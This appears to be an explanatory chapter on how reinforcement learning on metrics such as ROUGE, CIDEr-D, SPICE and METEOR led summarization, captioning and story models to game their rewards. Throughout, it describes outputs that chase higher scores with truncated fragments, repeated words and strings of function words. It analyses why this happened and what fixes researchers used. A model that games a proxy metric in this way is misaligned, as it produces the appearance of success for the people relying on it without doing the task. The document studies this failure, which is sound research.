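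In the horse example, the model can either stop after "on a" or continue. Suppose it usually predicts the wrong noun, and completions such as "on a street" score 1.15 on average. Stopping scores 1.20, so the end mark gets a credit of $+0.05$. If the model usually predicted the right noun and completions averaged 1.25, the end mark would get a credit of $-0.05$ and the fragment would tend to disappear. Training therefore favors stopping early when the metric rewards the start of a phrase and the model cannot reliably finish it.

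Shared credit leads to the same result on average, because the REINFORCE estimate is unbiased. A word that has no effect on the score appears in both lucky and unlucky samples, so the updates to its probability cancel out over enough samples. Rollouts reduce the number of samples needed, but they measure each word's contribution to the metric, not to the quality of the text. If a fragment raises the metric, more accurate credit only makes the model learn it faster. Liu and colleagues used rollouts to train a model on SPICE, and it produced long, repetitive captions.

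The practical benefit of rollouts is uncertain too. Liu and colleagues reported faster and steadier training than with the method of Ranzato and colleagues, which they had to run ten times to get its best result. But the two methods also introduced the reward differently, so the rollouts may not explain all of the improvement. Rennie and colleagues tried another word-by-word variant, which used the score of a greedy completion from each word's position as the baseline for that word, and found no significant gain on the same kind of data.

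Both approaches are still in use. *VinePPO* (2024) estimates the value of intermediate steps in a language model's reasoning by sampling several continuations from each. Standard GRPO gives every token of an output the same credit. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this reinforces the filler in a successful output as much as the step that made it succeed. *DRACO* (2026) replaces this uniform credit with a separate value for each step of a long task.

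### The model learns only from what it samples

Training can directly raise an output's probability only if the model samples that output, which limits how quickly the text can break down. For the same reason, training from random parameters does not work. Ranzato and colleagues never got plain REINFORCE to converge from a random start. According to Kiegeland and Kreutzer, a random translation model almost never samples an output with a BLEU score above zero, so it has nothing to learn from.

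Researchers therefore use a warm start, beginning with a model already trained by maximum likelihood. Ranzato and colleagues report that a trained model had a perplexity of about 50, which means it had roughly 50 likely choices for each word. A random model would have about 10,000. For a ten-word text, training thus reduces the effective number of candidates from $10^{40}$ to about $10^{17}$, and most of those that remain are reasonably fluent. The early samples are therefore close to ordinary language, even if the metric would also give high scores to text that is not.

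Training can take a very long time to make an improbable word likely, even if that word earns the highest reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) simulated single word choices from a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, one of which earned the highest reward. That token became the most probable choice within 100,000 updates only if it started as the second most probable. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found the limit less strict in real translation training, where more reference words left the lowest ranks when the researchers used a baseline or sampled at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities and makes the samples more varied.

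The same limit applies to words that would ruin the text. A captioner with a warm start will almost never sample "parliament" after "a man riding a horse", so it can't learn to write it there, even if some flaw in the metric would reward it. But prepositions and articles are plausible nearly everywhere. After "horse", "on" and "a" are both normal continuations, and only the end mark that follows them is unusual. The chance of sampling all three is $0.10\times0.60\times0.02=0.0012$. If the chance were similar for every picture, one pass through the 113,287 training images of Rennie and colleagues would produce about 136 captions with such an ending. This is probably one reason why broken output from these systems tends to be common words in bad arrangements rather than random vocabulary.

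The warm start keeps the text readable only early in training, because each update changes the model that writes the next samples. Once "on a" is a common ending, the model also samples longer versions, such as "on a with a", that it would hardly ever have produced before. If one of these scores slightly higher, it becomes common too. A series of small changes, each of which raised the score, can therefore lead to text that the original model would have given almost no probability. Nothing in the update itself moves the model back toward its original language. As the model puts more probability on its most likely choices, it also samples fewer alternatives, including the grammatical captions it would need to sample again to recover.

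## Summarizers trained on ROUGE

In 2017, Paulus and colleagues at Salesforce trained one summarization network in three ways and had people rate the summaries. The version trained only on ROUGE produced summaries so unreadable that several later groups designed their systems to avoid the same result.

### One network, three kinds of training

The main dataset was CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles with bullet-point summaries. It has 286,817 articles for training and 11,487 for testing. After Paulus and colleagues cut articles to at most 800 tokens and summaries to at most 100, the average article had 632 tokens and the average summary had 53, which is several sentences. They also trained on 589,284 New York Times articles, whose abstracts averaged 40 tokens and paraphrased more freely.

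The network was an encoder-decoder that could also copy words directly from the article. Paulus and colleagues added several methods to reduce repetition, a persistent problem in earlier summarizers. One attention mechanism discouraged the decoder from returning to the same part of the article, and another let it attend to what it had already written. Beam search gave a probability of zero to any word that would complete a three-word sequence already in the summary. This rule applied to all three versions, so it can't explain the differences between them by itself, but it would have hidden any tendency of ROUGE training to make the model repeat itself.

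The first version used only maximum-likelihood training. The other two started from its parameters. One continued with self-critical training, using ROUGE-L as the reward and no likelihood term. The other minimized a weighted sum of the reinforcement learning loss and the likelihood loss.

### The highest score and the lowest readability

Paulus and colleagues picked 100 test articles at random and recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The raters saw each article with the reference and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. Five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the article's important parts).

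| Training | ROUGE-1, whole test set | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone raised ROUGE-1 by 2.86 points and lowered readability by 2.58. The table of ratings has no margins of error, but a later study from the same laboratory, *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018), gives an idea of their size. Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues also had five people rate 100 summaries, and their 95% confidence intervals for readability extended less than 0.2 points either way. The drop to 4.18 is far too large to be chance, but the mixed version's lead of 0.28 over maximum likelihood is only slightly larger than chance could produce.

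Relevance fell too, even though Lin had validated ROUGE as a measure of content. Perhaps the additional matching words carried little information. The raters may also have marked down the content of summaries they found hard to read. Fabbri and colleagues later had crowd workers and experts rate the same news summaries on four qualities, and the crowd workers hardly distinguished between the four. They gave the "camera camera camera" summary 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency, while the experts gave it 1.7 and 5.0. Across all summaries, the two groups' ratings were almost uncorrelated. The relevance ratings from Mechanical Turk may therefore partly reflect readability.

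One published example shows what the raters objected to. The article is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who could not start a race in Bahrain because of a technical fault. The ROUGE-only model's summary begins with two good sentences about this, but many fragments follow, such as "Button has out-qualified" and "Lewis Hamilton has", and the text ends with "In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 44.00 for the mixed version and 41.58 for maximum likelihood. Those two summaries both contain a sentence that begins "He quizzed after Nico Rosberg accused", with no indication of whom he quizzed. The maximum-likelihood summary, which came from the model before it was trained on ROUGE, also includes the fragment "The Briton."

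The paper's abstract reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16, 5.7 points above the previous best, and says that people judged the model's summaries to be of higher quality. But the score came from the least readable version of the model, while the favorable ratings were for the mixed version, which improved on the previous best by 4.41 points. Paulus and colleagues were more open in a company blog post, Salesforce AI Research's *Your TLDR by an ai* (2017), writing that their models with the highest ROUGE scores "generated barely-readable summaries". Chen and Bansal (2018) left the 41.16 out of their comparison with earlier systems in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* because of that model's poor readability.

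On the New York Times articles, both ROUGE-trained versions again scored well above the maximum-likelihood version. Paulus and colleagues collected human ratings only for CNN/Daily Mail, so it is unknown whether the New York Times summaries also became less readable.

### Why the summaries broke near the end

Paulus and colleagues describe the most common fault of the ROUGE-only model as "short and truncated sentences towards the end". They report no experiment on why the fault appeared there, but the way ROUGE is calculated suggests a reason.

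They reported ROUGE as an F-score. If the reward took the same form, its penalty for superfluous words was weak. For a reference of $m$ words, a summary of $n$ words and $M$ matches between them, the F-score is

$$F=\frac{2M}{m+n}$$

Suppose the model adds $k$ words, $j$ of which match something new in the reference. The score rises if

$$\frac{2(M+j)}{m+n+k}>\frac{2M}{m+n},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \frac{j}{k}>\frac{F}{2}$$

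Adding words raises the score if the fraction of them that match is more than half the current score. The mixed version's ROUGE-L score was 36.90, or 0.369 as a fraction, so more than about 18% of the added words would have to match. A few common words and the names of the people in the story can reach that rate without forming a sentence.

Fluent text also scores well at the start of a summary. In slides for a talk, *Abstractive Text Summarization with Deep Learning*, Paulus (2019) notes that 60% of the important information in CNN/Daily Mail is in the first third of the article, and that copying words is the "safest" way to a high ROUGE score. The opening sentences of a news story are grammatical and share many words with the reference. Once the model has used them, it is less able to predict what else the reference contains, although it can still guess some of the words. Putting those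 words in a complete sentence would require others, many of which would not match the reference and would lower the score. The model can avoid this by writing only the likely words.

ROUGE-L may also have encouraged the stray full stops. The fragments about Button and Hamilton look like pieces of a single sentence in the wrong order. Suppose the reference said "Hamilton has out-qualified and finished ahead of Rosberg", and the model wrote "out-qualified finished ahead of Rosberg Hamilton has". ROUGE-L credits only five of the model's words if they form one sentence, because "Hamilton has" comes too late. With a full stop before "Hamilton", it credits all seven, because the version of ROUGE-L for longer summaries pools the matches from separate sentences. A model that produces the right words in the wrong order can therefore score higher by ending its sentences early.

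Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length, and often broke off abruptly there. The same inequality would explain this. ROUGE-2 scores on this dataset were about 0.16, so continuing raises the score if just 8% of the new word pairs match, and training does little to encourage stopping.

This explanation is an inference from the formula. Paulus and colleagues hypothesized more generally that the likelihood loss, being in effect a language model, captures readability better than ROUGE does. In the blog post, they added that the ROUGE reward helps a summary cover the important information while the likelihood loss keeps the language fluent. The ratings fit this view. But the mixed version also had a lower ROUGE-1 score than the ROUGE-only one, so the likelihood loss may have helped partly by limiting how far the model optimized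 ROUGE, apart from any effect on grammar.

### ROUGE combined with other rewards

Later groups usually kept a likelihood term and added other rewards to ROUGE. Kryściński and colleagues, including all three 2017 researchers, wanted summaries to copy less from the article. Only 10.86% of word pairs in the 2017 mixed version's summaries were absent from the article, compared with 52.07% in the references. The new reward weighted ROUGE-L at 0.9 and novelty at 0.1. They measured novelty as the share of distinct three-word sequences in the summary that were absent from the article. A very short summary could easily have a high share, so they multiplied the share by the ratio of the summary's length to the reference's. They also built a separate language model into the decoder.

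| Training, with the likelihood term | ROUGE-1 | New three-word runs |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 39.21 | 25.35% |
| ROUGE-L | 41.02 | 24.16% |
| ROUGE-L and novelty | 40.61 | 39.90% |
| ROUGE-L and novelty, with language model | 40.72 | 37.31% |

With the novelty reward, the model wrote far more phrases of its own with little loss in ROUGE. But novelty doesn't measure grammar either, because an ungrammatical three-word run also counts as new if it is absent from the article. Kryściński and colleagues showed this with a crude baseline that inserted a few random words into the summaries of the model without a reward. The share of new three-word runs rose from 25.35% to 26.45%, while ROUGE-1 fell by only 0.59. In one of the example summaries they print from their final model, a police officer "survived with a bullet wound a boston hospital".

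Their raters gave the final model 6.35 out of 10 for readability. Two earlier systems, neither of them trained on ROUGE, got 6.76 and 6.79. Kryściński and colleagues did not have people rate the version with the ROUGE reward alone, so the effects of the two rewards cannot be separated. The novelty reward is the likelier cause of the lower score. The 2017 mixed version had almost the same architecture and the same balance between reward and likelihood, but no novelty reward, and raters found it at least as readable as the maximum-likelihood model.

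In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) tried to make the reward depend more on content. Their first reward was a version of ROUGE-L that gives more weight to important words. They identified these words with a classifier trained on a reading-comprehension dataset, in which they treated the words people had marked as answers as important. Their second reward came from a classifier that estimates whether each sentence of the summary follows logically from the reference. It gave very short sentences misleadingly high scores, so Pasunuru and Bansal, too, multiplied by a length ratio. They switched between rewards from one batch of training examples to the next, so they did not have to choose a weight for each reward.

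They included a likelihood term in every reinforcement learning experiment "to ensure good readability". ROUGE-1 rose from 39.41 with maximum likelihood to 39.99 with plain ROUGE-L as the reward and 40.43 with the two new rewards. People compared 100 of the final model's summaries with those of the pointer-generator network, a 2017 maximum-likelihood summarizer with a similar design. They found the new model's summary more readable in 54 cases and the older model's in 33, and saw no difference in 13. A model trained with a ROUGE-based reward can therefore write readable summaries, at least when training includes a likelihood term. The ROUGE-L reward also raised ROUGE-1 by only 0.58 points here, compared with 1.57 for the mixed version and 2.86 for the ROUGE-only version in the 2017 reinforcement learning experiments.

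Many of these systems also clean up their output with fixed rules, so the finished summaries are poor evidence of whether the reward taught the model to write fragments. Zhang, Xu and Wang (2019), in *Pretraining-Based Natural Language Generation for Text Summarization*, added a ROUGE-L reward and a likelihood term to a summarizer built on the pretrained language model BERT. The reward raised the average of three ROUGE scores by 0.30. They blocked repeated three-word runs, as Paulus and colleagues had, and also deleted duplicate sentences and any sentence of fewer than three words. The last rule would have removed "In." and "And." from the Button summary but kept "Lewis Hamilton has."

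### Using ROUGE only to choose sentences

Chen and Bansal split the summarizer into two networks. An extractor selects sentences from the article one at a time, and a rewriter shortens and paraphrases each of them. They applied the reward only to the extractor, warning that reinforcement learning on individual words could lead to "gaming the metric at the cost of language fluency".

Chen and Bansal first trained both networks with maximum likelihood. CNN/Daily Mail does not indicate which article sentences a summary draws on, so they matched each reference sentence with the article sentence that had the highest ROUGE-L recall against it. The extractor learned to select these article sentences, and the rewriter learned to turn each into the matching reference sentence. In the reinforcement learning stage, the extractor selected a sentence, the rewriter rewrote it, and the ROUGE-L score of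 the result was the extractor's reward. The rewriter's parameters stayed fixed, so if it produced a fragment that scored well, the extractor became more likely to choose the same article sentence, but the rewriter didn't become more likely to write fragments.

The extractor also decides when to stop. Its reward for stopping is the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary, and it gets no reward for sentences beyond the number in the reference. This removes much of the incentive to add text for a few more matches.

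Reinforcement learning raised the system's ROUGE-1 score from 38.38 to 40.04. The gain of 1.66 points is about as large as that of the 2017 mixed version, although the training did not change the rewriter's word probabilities. An extra step that picks the least repetitive combination of rewritten sentences brought the score to 40.88. Chen and Bansal also tried training the rewriter on ROUGE in preliminary experiments, but the overall score did not improve. They suspected that rewarding sentences individually led to repetition between them.

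Chen and Bansal asked human judges to compare their final system with the pointer-generator network. In 300 judgments of readability, the judges preferred the new system 133 times and the pointer-generator 128 times, with 39 ties. A difference of five judgments is well within chance, so it doesn't establish the better readability that Chen and Bansal report. The result does support their more modest claim that the reward did not harm fluency.

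Training a model to choose sentences by ROUGE can still raise ROUGE without improving other metrics. When Chen and Bansal used the extractor without the rewriter, reinforcement learning raised ROUGE-1 from 40.17 to 41.47 but lowered METEOR from 22.81 to 22.35. The summaries consisted entirely of sentences from the article, so training may have worsened the choice of content but could not have made the individual sentences less grammatical.

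### What the experts thought of these systems

The papers' results are hard to compare because they used different raters and questions. Fabbri and colleagues had three experts rate many of the same systems on the same 100 articles. The table below also includes Bottom-Up and RNES. Bottom-Up is a maximum-likelihood system that restricts which words the decoder may copy. RNES only selects sentences, and was trained with a reward that combines ROUGE with a score for coherence between sentences. Fluency is the quality of individual sentences, and coherence is how well they fit together. Both are rated on a scale up to 5.

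| System | ROUGE-L | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, no ROUGE reward | 35.99 | 4.79 | 3.29 |
| Bottom-Up, no ROUGE reward | 38.15 | 4.42 | 2.73 |
| ROUGE with importance and entailment rewards | 36.79 | 4.86 | 3.44 |
| ROUGE with novelty reward | 37.30 | 3.65 | 2.28 |
| ROUGE for choosing sentences, then rewriting | 38.06 | 4.50 | 2.38 |
| RNES, sentences copied whole | 37.19 | 4.81 | 3.71 |

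Pasunuru and Bansal's system had the highest fluency of all the abstractive systems (those that write their own sentences) without large-scale pretraining. Kryściński and colleagues' system, which was rewarded for novelty, had the lowest fluency of any system in the study and also came last on the other three qualities. Its ROUGE-L score was nevertheless higher than the pointer-generator network's. The experts rated the pointer-generator network 1.14 points higher on fluency on a five-point scale, whereas the original raters had put the gap between the two systems at only 0.41 points on a ten-point scale.

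These ratings do not show that a ROUGE reward generally damages fluency. Bottom-Up was trained without such a reward but was rated less fluent than Pasunuru and Bansal's system, which used one. Chen and Bansal's system scored below the pointer-generator network although its wording was never trained on ROUGE, so other parts of a system's design matter. That system's low coherence probably comes from its rewriter, which processes each sentence separately.

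The experts did not rate any system whose wording had been trained on ROUGE without a likelihood term. The evidence that ROUGE alone makes summaries unreadable therefore comes mainly from the 2017 experiment, which used one network and ratings for 100 articles. Its result discouraged later groups from repeating the experiment, and their milder results come from systems with safeguards.

The study also casts doubt on ROUGE-L as a reward. Chen and Bansal used it for single sentences because they considered it a better measure of fluency within a sentence. But when Fabbri and colleagues ranked the systems by fluency and by each metric, the rank correlation was 0.26 for ROUGE-L and 0.52 for ROUGE-1. These figures are for whole summaries, so they don't directly test Chen and Bansal's use of the metric, but they suggest that taking word order into account, as ROUGE-L does, does little to prevent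 broken sentences.

By then, pretraining on large text collections had improved summarizers more than any ROUGE reward had. T5, a pretrained model from 2019 that learned to summarize by maximum likelihood, scored 41.72 on ROUGE-L and received a fluency rating of 4.93.

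## Captions and picture stories: cut-off endings, repetition and nonsense

A photo caption is only about ten words long, so a captioning model has far fewer chances to make mistakes than a summarizer, but training on a metric still produced broken captions. Captioners trained on CIDEr stopped in the middle of a phrase, and one trained on SPICE repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Programs that told stories about photographs did even worse, writing strings of function words when the reward was METEOR or ROUGE.

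### How CIDEr scores a caption

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, proposed a metric of how closely a caption resembles what most people write about the same picture. It gives each n-gram of one to four words a weight that depends on how rare it is. Let $h_k(s)$ be the number of times n-gram $k$ occurs in sentence $s$, $N$ the number of pictures in the dataset, and $N_k$ the number of pictures with $k$ in at least one reference. The weight is

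$$g_k(s)=\frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)}\,\log\frac{N}{N_k}$$

Among 5,000 pictures, a word pair that occurs in the references of half of them has a rarity factor of $\log 2=0.69$, while a pair that occurs in the references of only one has a factor of $\log 5000=8.5$.

The weights of all n-grams of length $n$ form a vector $g^n$, and the metric compares the caption's vector with that of each reference by the cosine of the angle between them. Captioning researchers mostly train on a variant called CIDEr-D, which the evaluation server for the COCO photographs also uses:

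$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n(c,S)=\frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{-\frac{(l(c)-l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}}\cdot\frac{\min\big(g^n(c),g^n(s_j)\big)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

Here $c$ is the caption, $s_1,\dots,s_m$ are the references, $l$ is the length in words, and $\sigma=6$. The final score is the average over $n=1$ to 4. A caption that copied a picture's only reference would score 10. Good systems in 2016 averaged about 1, which papers usually print as 100.

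Vedantam and colleagues modified CIDEr to make CIDEr-D because they expected people to game the metric. The basic version reduced words to their stems, so captions weren't penalized for using the wrong word forms. Long captions that repeated words likely to match also sometimes scored higher. CIDEr-D keeps the word forms and uses an exponential factor to lower the score when the caption's length differs from the reference's. It also takes a minimum in the numerator so that repeated n-grams don't earn extra credit, as clipping does in BLEU.

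Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr by asking people which of two captions was more similar to a reference. On a set of photographs with 48 references each, CIDEr matched the majority's choice 84% of the time. The captions came from people and from five early systems, none trained on CIDEr.

### Captions that stop at "with a"

When Rennie and colleagues trained captioners on CIDEr-D, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" at first accounted for most of the gains, despite the metric's length factor and clipping. CIDEr-D treats a caption as a list of n-grams, which doesn't show whether the sentence is finished.

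The length factor may even have encouraged the fragments. Suppose the reference has ten words, roughly the average for COCO, and the model has written "a tall building with a clock tower", which has seven. The length factor is $e^{-9/72}=0.88$. Adding "with a" makes nine words and raises the factor to $e^{-1/72}=0.99$, a gain of 12% if the similarity stays the same. Adding "with a flag" would raise the factor at least as much, but "flag" is a rare word with a large weight, and if it matches nothing in the reference, it lowers the cosine a lot. "With" and "a" lower it much less, because CIDEr gives common words small weights so that matching them adds little to the score.

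To solve the problem, Rennie and colleagues counted the end-of-sentence mark as a word in both the caption and the references. A caption that stops after "with a" then contains the pair "a" plus end mark, and longer runs that include it. Hardly any human caption ends this way, so these n-grams have nearly the maximum weight and match nothing. A caption that ends in "tower" can match every reference that also ends in "tower". Rennie and colleagues report that the change "completely resolved this issue", but add that the training program must also assign the reward to the first end mark the model produces. Otherwise the model gets no reward for finishing a sentence and writes run-on captions.

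Video captions were cut off in the same way. In *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning*, Phan, Henter and colleagues (2017) trained a model on short clips with 20 human captions each, and it produced captions such as "a woman is talking to a". They suspected that the model struggled to predict the right final word, while pairs like "to a" were common enough in the references to raise the score. They too added the end mark to the references, which largely prevented incomplete captions.

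Counting the end mark makes the model finish the phrase, but the phrase may still be filler. Rennie and colleagues captioned a photograph of a red car in the water near a city. Their maximum-likelihood model's first choice was "a red car parked on the side of a body of water", and their CIDEr-trained model's was "a red car is in the water with a city". Another CIDEr-trained model described a different scene as "a scooter parked in front of a building with a building". The pictures come from a collection of objects in unusual places, which is harder than COCO. Rennie and colleagues judged their best CIDEr-trained models more accurate on such pictures than their maximum-likelihood ones.

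### Nearly half the captions

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (2018), Guo, Chang and colleagues trained captioners on COCO with CIDEr as the reward and self-critical updates, then counted captions that ended in phrases such as "with a", "on a" or "of a". A model without attention produced these bad endings in 46.4% of its captions, while the maximum-likelihood model it started from produced none.

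| Training, model without attention | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Bad endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 89.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 | 24.2 | 0% |
| CIDEr reward | 101.8 | 31.2 | 53.1 | 24.6 | 46.4% |
| CIDEr reward, bad endings deleted | 96.1 | 30.3 | 52.9 | 23.9 | 0% |
| CIDEr reward, 4-gram limit | 96.7 | 29.1 | 51.4 | 23.9 | 0% |
| CIDEr reward, language-model limit | 99.4 | 30.9 | 52.7 | 24.6 | 0% |

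Deleting the endings lowered CIDEr by 5.7 points, nearly half of the 12.0 points that training had gained. A model with attention gave similar results. It ended 43.7% of its captions badly, and deleting those endings lowered its score from 105.7 to 100.8. On COCO's official test server, 72.7% of this model's captions ended badly. Individual broken captions could score far above the average for complete ones. "A man doing a trick on a skateboard on a" got 146.5.

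Guo and colleagues kept the reward unchanged but restricted the words the model could choose. They collected every four-word sequence that occurred at least five times in the human training captions. During training, the model could pick a word only if the previous three words and the new one formed one of these sequences. This reduced the average number of choices from more than 9,000 to 56. If the sequences include the end mark, which the rule needs in order to work, the model can no longer stop after "tower with a", because people don't end captions that way. Guo and colleagues also drew ten samples per picture and trained only on the best one. Training then took about half as long.

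The 4-gram limit removed the bad endings, but its scores were hardly better than those from simply deleting them, and were worse on BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L. A small neural language model trained on the same captions worked better. The captioner could use only words to which the language model assigned more than a minimum probability, given the whole caption so far rather than only the previous three words. With attention, this version produced no fragments and reached a CIDEr score of 105.9, slightly above the unrestricted model's 105.7.

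Ten volunteers compared captions for 200 pictures from the two models with attention, one trained with the 4-gram limit and one without. They preferred the limited model 400 times and the unrestricted one 251 times, and rated the two about the same 349 times. The preference is clear, but smaller than the unrestricted model's bad endings would suggest. If its share of bad endings was the same on these pictures, about 437 of the 1,000 comparisons involved one. Some volunteers must have accepted a caption with a missing last word, perhaps because the rest of it was accurate or the rival caption had other faults.

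### Did the baseline leave out the end mark?

Guo and colleagues used the same training method as Rennie and colleagues and published their results more than a year after the end-mark fix was described. They don't mention counting the end mark in the reward. The most likely explanation for the 46.4% is that their program did not count it.

Later work supports this. *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token* (Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi, 2023) found that leaving out the end mark can raise a model's CIDEr-D score by up to 4.1 points through trivial fragments. This is close to the 5.7 and 4.9 points that Guo and colleagues' models lost when the endings were deleted. According to the documentation of *SacreEOS*, a tool for recording how a project handles the end mark, most captioning projects follow one of two versions of self-critical training, one with the end mark and one without,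 and the choice significantly affects both the captions and the scores. Guo and colleagues built on a publicly available program, so they may have inherited the omission without noticing.

The failure was partly due to how the reward was coded, so the 46.4% should not be taken as the usual result of training on CIDEr. Rennie and colleagues' comparable model, trained with the end mark on a larger set of pictures, scored 106.3, compared with 101.8 for Guo and colleagues' model, which produced fragments. But the end mark is easy to leave out. CIDEr-D's inventors did not include one because they meant the metric for finished sentences. A programmer who uses the standard metric as the reward therefore gets the version that produces fragments, and its higher scores give no reason to look for a mistake. Hu and colleagues complain that the resulting confusion makes published scores hard to compare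 and forces new projects to choose between lower scores and unsatisfactory captions.

### Repeating words to reach the expected length

The length factor in CIDEr-D was meant to discourage repetition, and it mostly did on COCO, but it encouraged repetition on longer captions. *CIDEr-R* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021) used Portuguese image descriptions that people had posted on Instagram for followers with impaired vision. These descriptions average 38 words, with a standard deviation of 27, compared with 10.5 words and a standard deviation of 2.2 for COCO. Each picture has only one reference.

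CIDEr-D's length factor depends on the difference in word count between the description and the reference, however long the reference is. A sensible 20-word description of a picture with a 38-word reference is 18 words short, so its score is multiplied by $e^{-324/72}=0.011$, a loss of 99%. Repeating words until the description has 38 removes this penalty. The repeated words add no credit because of clipping, and they lower the cosine, but this loss is small compared with the ninetyfold gain from length.

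A model trained on CIDEr-D learned to repeat words. One of its descriptions, translated into English, begins "aerial aerial aerial photo of the city of Florianópolis showing houses houses". Dos Santos and colleagues also trained a model on COCO with one reference caption per picture, most of them long. It described one photograph as "a black and white cat sitting in a mirror looking in a mirror".

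Their alternative, CIDEr-R, divides the difference in length by the length of the reference, so the 20-word description gets a length factor of 0.80. A second factor, for repetition, falls when a word occurs more or less often in the caption than in the reference. CIDEr-R combines the two in a geometric mean, weighted 0.8 for repetition and 0.2 for length. With this reward, the model wrote "a cat sitting in front of a mirror". Dos Santos and colleagues did not have people rate the trained models' output, so the evidence for better captions consists of such examples and automatic scores.

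### SPICE and the thirty-word caption

The SPICE metric ignores n-grams. In *SPICE*, Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) argued that shared word sequences are a poor guide to shared meaning. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "a giraffe standing on top of a green field" share five words in a row but describe very different pictures.

SPICE first runs a grammatical parser on each caption. A set of rules then turns the result into a scene graph, which is a list of the objects in the caption, their attributes, and the relations between them. For the tennis caption, the list has six entries:

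- two objects, "girl" and "court"
- three attributes, "young" and "standing" for the girl and "tennis" for the court
- one relation, "girl on top of court"

The metric merges the references for a picture into a single graph and counts the entries that match, accepting synonyms. With $M$ matches, $n$ entries in the caption's graph and $m$ in the references' graph, the score is the F-score

$$\text{SPICE}=\frac{2M}{m+n}$$

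Anderson and colleagues compared metrics with human judgments of the entries in the 2015 captioning contest. The correlation was 0.88 for SPICE, 0.53 for METEOR and 0.43 for CIDEr. They warned that SPICE "neglects fluency" and assumes captions are well formed, so a program could game it by listing objects, attributes and relations without regard to grammar. They suggested adding a measure of fluency where this assumption fails, but left it out of SPICE to keep the metric simple.

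Within months, Liu and colleagues used SPICE as a reward and confirmed the warning. Their model's caption for a photograph of a fire truck begins "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street" and mentions a bus three more times before breaking off. The model trained with maximum likelihood also mistook the truck for a bus, but described it in a normal sentence.

The formula explains the repetition. An entry appears in the graph only once, however often the caption mentions it, so a second "bus" or "street" doesn't change $M$, $n$ or the score. A new relation between objects already in the caption, such as "street with bus", adds an entry that may or may not match. As with ROUGE's F-score, an extra entry raises the expected score if its chance of matching is more than half the current score. SPICE scores on COCO are typically around 0.2, so a chance of just over 10% is enough. The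 references' graph combines the details from at least five human captions, so it has many entries to match. The model can therefore raise its expected score by repeatedly connecting the same few objects with "on", "with" and "in front of".

SPICE also gives the model little incentive to end a caption. Liu and colleagues print four captions from the SPICE-trained model, and each is exactly 30 words long, the length at which their program cut captions off. Three of the four break off after "on", "holding a" or "on top of".

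### Adding CIDEr to SPICE

Liu and colleagues fixed the reward by adding CIDEr to SPICE with equal weight, and called the sum SPIDEr. CIDEr scores were about 1.0 and SPICE scores about 0.2, so CIDEr contributes most of the total. It discourages repetition, because repeated phrases earn no further credit and move the caption's length away from that of the references. The new model captioned the fire truck as "a red fire truck is on a city street".

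They then had raters judge three models' captions for 492 test pictures. One model was trained by maximum likelihood, one on SPIDEr, and one on a weighted sum of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE. Three people rated each caption as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority decided. For the maximum-likelihood model, 38% of captions were rated okay or better. Both metric-trained models did significantly better, and the SPIDEr model beat the model trained on the four older metrics by four percentage points. On a separate set of 505 pictures, raters found 87% of human captions okay or better, so all three models were still far behind people.

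Training on metrics thus improved captions according to human raters, which is easy to overlook among the reports of fragments and repetition. However, the four definitions given to the raters concern whether a caption describes the main objects correctly, specifically and completely, and none mentions grammar. A slightly awkward caption that named the right objects could count as excellent, so the study is better evidence of accuracy than of fluency. Liu and colleagues had already dropped the model trained on SPICE alone, so no ratings show how much people would have disliked its captions.

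### Picture stories made of function words

The most complete breakdown came from a harder task, in which Wang and colleagues trained a program to write a story about five photographs from a Flickr album. Each album has five human stories as references. The program encodes the five pictures together, writes a sentence for each, and joins the sentences. Starting from a maximum-likelihood model, they trained four versions, each with a different overlap metric as the reward.

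| Reward | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood) | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| METEOR | 68.1 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| BLEU | 62.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| CIDEr | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |
| Learned reward | 63.8 | 14.1 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 9.4 |

A story from the METEOR-trained model opens with "We had a great time to have a lot of the." and ends with two sentences made up almost entirely of "the", "and", "it" and "were to be". The ROUGE-trained model wrote "we the was a . and to the ." five times, once for each picture.

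Stories are more prone to this than captions. People who caption the same photograph mostly name the same things, but people who tell a story about it invent feelings, relationships and events. For a picture of two children on a porch, one writer described a first day at school and another a quarrel between siblings. The program has little chance of predicting such words, but almost every story contains "the", "was", "a" and "to". METEOR favors recall, and its penalty for scattered matches is limited, so a long string of likely function words scores well.

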